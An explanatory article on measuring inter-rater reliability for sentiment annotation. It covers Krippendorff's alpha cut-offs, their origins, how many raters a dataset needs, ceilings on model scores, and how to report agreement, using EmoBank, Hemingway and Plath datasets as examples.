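Ten workers rated each text in EmoBank, five for the writer's emotion and five for what an average reader would feel. Buechel and Hahn give the example of a headline about Italy beating France in the World Cup final, which may be neutral for the journalist but upsetting for a French reader. The reader ratings were significantly further from neutral than the writer ratings. An alpha calculated from all ten raters therefore wrongly treats them as interchangeable.

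The published agreement figures for each question don't show how much this matters. Buechel and Hahn correlated each rater's scores with the average of all the ratings for that question, including the rater's own, and got 0.698 for the writer's feelings and 0.738 for the reader's. That overlap raises the figures, so they can't be compared directly with 0.34. Five raters who agreed no more than chance would get about 0.45 on this measure. The correlation between two different raters works out to about 0.36 for the writer question and 0.43 for the reader question.

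Both correlations are higher than 0.34. This may be because people agree less when they answer different questions, or because alpha counts steady differences between raters as error and these correlations do not. If the different questions explained the whole gap, readers' and writers' true valences would have a correlation of about 0.75, and the ceiling for a model that perfectly predicted the average of the two would rise only from 0.915 to 0.92.

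The mixture matters more for a researcher who wants to predict only one of the two feelings. Under the same assumption, a model that perfectly predicted readers' feelings would correlate at only 0.86 with the ten-rating average. A researcher interested only in readers' feelings should score the model against the five reader ratings alone, even though using half as many ratings lowers the ceiling to about 0.89.

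### The model that always answers neutral

Error measured in points can be misleading on literary text, because most sentences in a novel are close to neutral. In *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, Suslov and Hashimoto trained five versions of BERT, a small language model, to score literary sentences from 1 to 10. For training data, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored one sentence from each of 10,889 works in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Suslov and Hashimoto then tested the BERT models on the Hemingway novel.

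The raters' average was between 4 and 6 for 84.1% of the Hemingway sentences, so a model that always predicts 5 had the lowest mean absolute error of any model tested.

| Model | Error, all 1,923 sentences | Error, 305 non-neutral sentences | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 0.597 | 1.962 | undefined |
| BERT-small | 0.717 | 0.982 | 0.468 |
| BERT-base | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.580 |
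| BERT-large | 0.769 | 0.887 | 0.589 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.822 | 1.116 | 0.604 |

The constant answer was off by almost two points, and never came within one point of the raters, on the 305 sentences they scored below 4 or above 6, which are the sentences a scholar is most likely to care about. On the rest of the novel, the published averages imply that the constant answer was off by about 0.34 points and BERT-base by about 0.73. BERT-base has the larger overall error because near-neutral sentences outnumber the others by five to one.

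The share of neutral sentences depends on which scores a researcher counts as neutral. Bizzoni and Feldkamp counted only scores from 5 to 6 as neutral in the same ratings, which left 687 sentences with some sentiment, more than twice as many as Suslov and Hashimoto's 305.

A correlation makes it obvious when a model gives every sentence the same score. Suslov and Hashimoto used Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of sentences the model and the raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Tau tends to be lower than Spearman correlation. Two Twitter-trained models had a tau of about 0.50 in this study, and Spearman correlations of 0.57 and 0.59 with the same Hemingway ratings in Bizzoni and Feldkamp's, so Gemma's tau of 0.604 probably corresponds to a Spearman correlation of around 0.7. That would be higher than the 0.62 that Lyngbaek and colleagues report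 for Hemingway, but still well below 0.87.

A model trained on another model's scores picks up that model's biases. Gemma tended to give very negative scores to sentences about violence, death or crime even when they were positive in the context of the story, which is a serious flaw when scoring a novel about killing a fish. Adding more language models might not fix this, because they may share the bias. In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026), three people and three language models rated the valence of song lyrics line by line. Two of the models, Gemini and LLaMA, had a correlation of 0.69 with each other, while correlations between models and people were lower.

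### From single sentences to the shape of a novel

Smoothing the scores of single sentences into a curve raises agreement between raters, because errors on neighboring sentences partly cancel. Bizzoni and Feldkamp's two raters had a Pearson correlation of 0.65 on single sentences and 0.92 after both sets of scores were smoothed.

Smoothing also raises the scores of sentiment tools. Syuzhet, a program that scores text by looking up words in a sentiment dictionary, treats "I am not lucky" as positive because it ignores the "not". Its correlation with the raters' average was only 0.48 on single sentences but 0.96 on the smoothed curves. When two raters correlate at 0.92, a tool's correlation with their average can be at most 0.98, so even this crude tool had almost no room to improve on the smoothed curves.

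Syuzhet's curve had correlations of 0.90 and 0.97 with the two raters' curves, an average of 0.935, while the raters' curves had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. Syuzhet therefore exceeded the strict bound, with the same measure used on both sides. But the margin is small, and a smoothed curve of one novel has only a few independent rises and falls, far fewer than its 1,923 sentences. Two slowly changing curves can also have a high correlation by chance. The result from this one book is weak evidence that Syuzhet would trace another equally well.

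## What reliability an evaluation dataset needs, and how to report it

The alpha that an evaluation dataset needs depends on how many ratings go into each gold value and on what the researcher wants to find out. EmoBank has an alpha of 0.34, and the Danish hymns in Fiction4 have an alpha of 0.72. But EmoBank averages ten ratings per sentence and the hymns only two, so both gold standards have a reliability of 0.84. Most researchers nevertheless compare alpha with fixed cut-offs, usually treating labels as reliable if alpha is at least 0.8 and as good enough for tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

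### Where 0.8 and 0.667 come from

Both numbers come from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Content analysts often have people code two features of the same texts, such as a newspaper article's topic and tone, and then look for a correlation between them. According to Reidsma and Carletta, Krippendorff observed that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the codes is below 0.8.

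Spearman's correction for attenuation shows how much unreliable coding weakens the measured correlation between two features. If both have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.24, and if both have a reliability of 0.667, it shrinks to 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 85 texts with perfect codes, 134 at a reliability of 0.8 and 194 at 0.667. The number rises smoothly as reliability falls, with no jump at the 0.8 or 0.667 cut-off.

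Krippendorff warned that the level of reliability a study needs depends entirely on how the researcher will use the codes, and that the errors have to be random, because patterned errors can create a false correlation. In later editions he was stricter and treated 0.8 as the minimum for serious work.

The cut-offs reached language research through Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996). Dialogue researchers were measuring agreement in at least four ways that could not be compared, none of which corrected for chance. Carletta proposed kappa as a common measure and passed on the content analysts' cut-offs for interpreting it, treating kappa and alpha as close enough to share them. Carletta also repeated the warning about intended use and added that dialogue may be inherently harder to code than the subject of a newspaper article.

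Other researchers adopted the numbers quickly. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* (1997) cites them "according to Carletta", with 0.68 as the lower boundary. In 2021 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave Carletta's article its 25-year Test-of-Time Award.

Carletta had criticized the way researchers used the cut-offs long before 2008, when she and Reidsma called the 0.8 rule irrelevant to machine learning. Krippendorff had been concerned with correlations between two sets of human codes, but a model's developer has only one set, the labels, and uses them to train and test the model. The arithmetic also differs, because when only the labels contain rater error, a correlation is multiplied by the square root of their reliability. At a reliability of 0.667, a perfect model still reaches a correlation of 0.82.

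### A lower cut-off for tweets

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović draw on their 17 datasets to recommend that sentiment labels have an alpha above 0.4 between raters and above 0.6 for self-agreement.

Only 12 of the 17 datasets provide evidence for the 0.4 cut-off, because the other five had one rater each and so have no figure for agreement between raters. Alpha was between 0.12 and 0.37 in five of the 12 and between 0.44 and 0.67 in the other seven. The cut-off falls between these two groups and separates the datasets where Mozetič and colleagues found problems with the labeling from those where they mostly did not. It doesn't show that labels with an alpha of 0.41 are good enough for any particular purpose.

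The usual cut-offs for alpha would have been too strict for these data. Only the Italian Facebook comments, with an alpha of 0.673, would have passed the lower cut-off. Yet the Polish and English classifiers, whose labels had alphas of 0.57 and 0.61, clearly learned something about sentiment.

The self-agreement cut-off is more useful because it identifies individual raters who need attention. The two main raters of the German tweets had self-agreements of 0.59 and 0.76. A classifier trained on the less consistent rater's labels stopped improving at 30,000 tweets, while one trained on the other's was still improving when the tweets ran out. In a separate set of tweets containing emojis, self-agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.72 once Mozetič and colleagues removed the poorly labeled Spanish tweets. Agreement between raters hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

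"Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification: The Role of Human Annotators" recommends measuring agreement between raters, and each rater's agreement with their own earlier labels, throughout the labeling. It also recommends having 20% of the tweets, rather than 15%, labeled twice. It says an experienced rater should settle extreme disagreements promptly and write a short guideline for similar cases.

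### Working back from the error a study can tolerate

A researcher can also decide how much error is acceptable and then find the alpha that guarantees the error stays within that limit. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, did this for a task in which people watched a video of someone moving blocks and recorded when the person picked up and released each block.

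They treated 300 times, each an average from three experts, as correct. They then simulated 49 raters by adding errors to these times. Each simulated rater had a different combination of systematic error (always too late by the same amount, on average) and random error, with seven levels of each, from zero to six video frames. After repeating this 100 times, they calculated each simulated rater's alpha with the correct times and the percentage error in the total time for the fastest part of the task. Plotting the percentage error against alpha showed the largest error to expect at each level of alpha.

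Beckler and colleagues needed an alpha of at least 0.985 to keep the error under 12%. The simulated raters' alphas never fell below 0.85, which would pass the usual cut-off, but their errors were as high as 39%. Five newly trained people then did the task, and all had an alpha above 0.9. The 0.985 cut-off still excluded one of them, whose error was relatively high.

The 0.985 figure is specific to this task, and the simulation assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Beckler and colleagues also note that a model built from one set of times may not suit people who move much more slowly. The method would work for sentiment, because it needs only a typical set of scores and a decision about which errors matter.

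Two raters with the same alpha can be suited to different uses. Suppose the true valences of a novel's sentences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 1–9 scale. Rater A scores every sentence exactly one point too high. Rater B is right on average but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1.06 points. Each has an interval alpha of 0.80 with the true valences. If the researcher wants the average sentiment of 1,900 sentences, A's average is wrong by a whole point and B's by about 0.02. But A is better for finding the most positive sentences, because A ranks them perfectly and B's scores have a correlation of only 0.82 with the true valences.

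### Whether to keep a fixed cut-off

A cut-off chosen in advance stops researchers from deciding that whatever agreement they got is enough. Hayes and Krippendorff show how to apply one while accounting for sampling error. In their example of 40 newspaper articles, ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Bootstrapping gave a 1% probability that the true alpha was below 0.7 and a 95% probability that it was below 0.8, so whether the labels were acceptable depended on the minimum the researcher had chosen. The bootstrap resampled pairs of ratings, not whole articles, so the interval is probably too narrow and the 1% too low.

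The difference function also affects whether labels pass a cut-off, since the nominal alpha for the same articles is only 0.48. Different fields use different scales. James notes that many researchers use the terms that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 to describe agreement. On their scale an alpha of 0.65 is "substantial", but by Krippendorff's standard it is too low even for tentative conclusions.

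Craggs and McGee Wood (2005), in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, argue that there are "no magic thresholds" and that people keep using them because they want a simple rule. They think researchers can accept lower agreement when looking for a relationship in a set of texts, if they demand stronger evidence for it. But they want near-perfect agreement for training data, because a model will copy its raters' inconsistency. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation supports this concern only for errors that follow a pattern.

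A more basic objection is that alpha may be a poor measure of reliability. In *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Xinshu Zhao and coauthors tested agreement coefficients in a controlled experiment with known correct answers, and found that kappa and alpha predicted true reliability poorly. They attribute this to the coefficients' assumption that raters guess as much as possible, which is close to Gwet's criticism of chance correction. If they are right, no cut-off for alpha can guarantee reliable labels.

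Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, still considers the consensus around 0.8 reasonable, but warns that one number cannot describe a whole annotation task. For sentiment data, a sensible compromise is to set a minimum based on the planned use before collecting labels, and apply it to the reliability of the gold standard rather than to agreement between two raters.

### How many raters a dataset needs

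Content analysts have good reason to look at single-rater reliability. As Artstein explains, they usually test agreement on a sample and then have one person code everything else, so most of the codes are only as reliable as one rater. Single-rater reliability is also the relevant figure for a sentiment dataset in which only some texts have two labels. But when every gold value is an average of several ratings, the relevant figure is the reliability of the mean.

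Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters, k, needed to reach a target reliability of the mean, R, from a single-rater reliability of r:

k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R))

For an R of 0.8 and an r of 0.34, this is 0.8 × 0.66 ÷ (0.34 × 0.2) = 7.8, so eight raters are enough. The table gives the number of raters for other values, rounded up.

| Single-rater reliability | R = 0.8 (ceiling 0.89) | R = 0.9 (ceiling 0.95) | R = 0.95 (ceiling 0.97) |
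|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.34 | 8 | 18 | 37 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.72 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

By this standard, EmoBank's ten ratings and the Plath poems' three are enough for an R of 0.8. The two ratings of *The Old Man and the Sea*, with an alpha of 0.61, give an R of only 0.76, which a third rater would raise above 0.8.

Even with an R of 0.8, any one gold score has a typical error of about 0.7 points if the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This is tolerable for scoring a model on thousands of sentences, but not for claiming that one sentence is half a point more positive than another.

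Researchers usually estimate r from a small pilot, so k is uncertain too. If the pilot's alpha is 0.34 with an interval from 0.25 to 0.43, the number of raters needed for an R of 0.8 could be from 6 to 12. Planning for 12 raters, which assumes the lowest alpha in the interval, is safer.

Some papers use "alpha" to mean not Krippendorff's alpha but Cronbach's, which is common in psychology and measures the reliability of an average or total. For ten raters like EmoBank's, Cronbach's alpha would be at least about 0.84, whereas Krippendorff's alpha is 0.34. Hayes and Krippendorff consider Cronbach's alpha suitable for averaged judgments but not for measuring how much raters agree.

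### What more raters cannot repair

Averaging ratings removes only errors that differ from rater to rater, so more ratings won't help when most readers miss the irony in a sentence or when readers disagree about its sentiment.

Some practices can also inflate agreement between raters. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, Krippendorff lists several, including recruiting close acquaintances, training raters without documenting the training, letting them discuss the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. These practices raise the r in the formula, so the formula gives a lower number of required raters even if the labels are no better. For a valid test, raters should work independently from the same written instructions, and people with similar qualifications should be able to replace them.

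A single r for a whole dataset can also be high even when raters can't judge some of the texts consistently. In a study Artstein describes, four people rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation. About half the replies were evasive ones, given when the character hadn't understood the user. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for replies that addressed the user's question, but only 0.10 for the evasive replies. The raters agreed that evasive replies were generally bad but not on which were worse. By the formula, two raters are enough for an R of 0.8 overall, but the evasive replies alone would need 38.

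Artstein recommends reporting agreement separately for each uniform part of the data. If a sentiment dataset mixes angry reviews with calm prose, overall agreement could be high even when raters agree on little except which source is more negative. Researchers should divide the texts by source or genre, not by the labels they received, because dividing by label artificially lowers alpha.

### Comparing two models on unreliable labels

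Rater error makes it harder to tell which of two models is better. Each model's measured correlation is its correlation with the true valence multiplied by the ceiling, so the gap between the models shrinks by the same factor, while the uncertainty in the measured gap grows.

Suppose two models correlate at 0.80 and 0.75 with the true valence and at 0.80 with each other, and the raters' r is 0.4. The table shows the expected measured scores. The last two columns give the numbers of texts and ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, calculated with the standard large-sample formula for two correlations measured on the same texts.

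| Ratings per text | R | Better model | Worse model | Gap | Texts needed | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.032 | 2,310 | 2,310 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.038 | 1,370 | 2,750 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.044 | 810 | 4,060 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.047 | 620 | 6,250 |
| No rater error | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.050 | 440 | – |

With one rating per text, the researcher needs more than five times as many texts as with perfect labels. Dividing both scores by the ceiling restores the gap to 0.05, but it also increases the uncertainty by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of texts needed.

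One rating per text requires the most texts but the fewest ratings. If texts are plentiful, as tweets are, a researcher who only wants to rank models should label more texts instead of adding raters, and have just enough texts rated twice to estimate r. A literary scholar often can't add texts. *The Old Man and the Sea* has 1,923 sentences. If r is 0.4, that is too few for this comparison with one rating per sentence, but enough with two. Neighboring sentences also tend to have similar sentiment, so a novel may provide less independent evidence than its sentence count suggests.

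The same happens with categorical labels. Suppose there are two labels and raters split 70/30 on every text. One model chooses the more popular label for 90% of the texts and the other for 85%, and the models disagree on 15%. Scored against one rater, their accuracies are 0.66 and 0.64. Scored against the majority of five raters, they are 0.77 and 0.74. Detecting the difference takes about 2,940 texts with one rater, 1,030 with five, and 460 if the gold label is always the more popular one.

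These calculations assume that errors are random. If a model ranks higher because it overuses the neutral label as the raters do, a larger test set will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### What to report

Studies do not judge or report reliability consistently. Beckler and colleagues looked at seven clinical studies of agreement published since 2015 and could not tell how four of them had decided what counted as good agreement. The other three each followed a different guideline. In language research, James cites a 2024 analysis of 591 datasets in which Klie and colleagues found inconsistent quality control and many papers that reported kappa without considering label imbalance, sample size or the raters' expertise.

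James recommends reporting confidence intervals, the rater design, missing ratings, how common each label is, and how widely the labels for each text are spread. James also points to work on "k-rater reliability", another name for the reliability of combined ratings. For a dataset that researchers will use to score models, a full report would cover the following:

1. **The raters and their task.** How many people took part, how many rated each text, what instructions and context they had, and whether they worked independently. If the number of ratings varies between texts, give the harmonic mean.
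2. **Alpha, with its difference function and a 95% interval.** Calculate it for the whole dataset and for each genre or source, and include a table of which labels raters confused.
3. **The reliability of the mean.** Use the number of ratings behind each gold value in the test set. If most texts have one rating, this is just single-rater reliability.
4. **The ceiling for the measure used to score models.** A ceiling for correlation says nothing about accuracy.
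5. **The human baseline.** Score each rater against the average of the others, leaving that rater out, and score the model against the same averages.

The sample has to be large enough for rare labels. As a rule of thumb, ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* recommends a sample large enough that raters would be expected to agree on each label at least five times by chance alone. That takes 125 texts if raters use a label for 20% of them, and about 1,400 sentences if they call only 6% of a novel's sentences positive.

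Testing whether agreement is significantly better than chance adds little. Two raters who score 2,000 texts with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.05 agree significantly more than chance, but their labels are nearly useless. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that the relevant comparison is with perfect agreement.

The Plath poems illustrate how the figures are related. The values below the alpha are estimates from the valence formulas, except for the model's score of 0.70, which is published.

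| Figure | Plath poems |
|---|---|
| Ratings per line | 3 |
| Alpha | 0.58 |
| Reliability of the mean | 0.81 |
| Ceiling against three raters | 0.90 |
| Best model against three raters | 0.70 |
| One rater against the other two | 0.65 |
| Best model against two raters | 0.67 |

The ceiling shows that a perfect model could score 0.20 higher than this one. Against the same two-rater averages, the model's lead over a human rater is only 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. A reader given only the alpha and the model's score might instead conclude that the model had beaten human agreement by 0.12 and that there was nothing left to improve.
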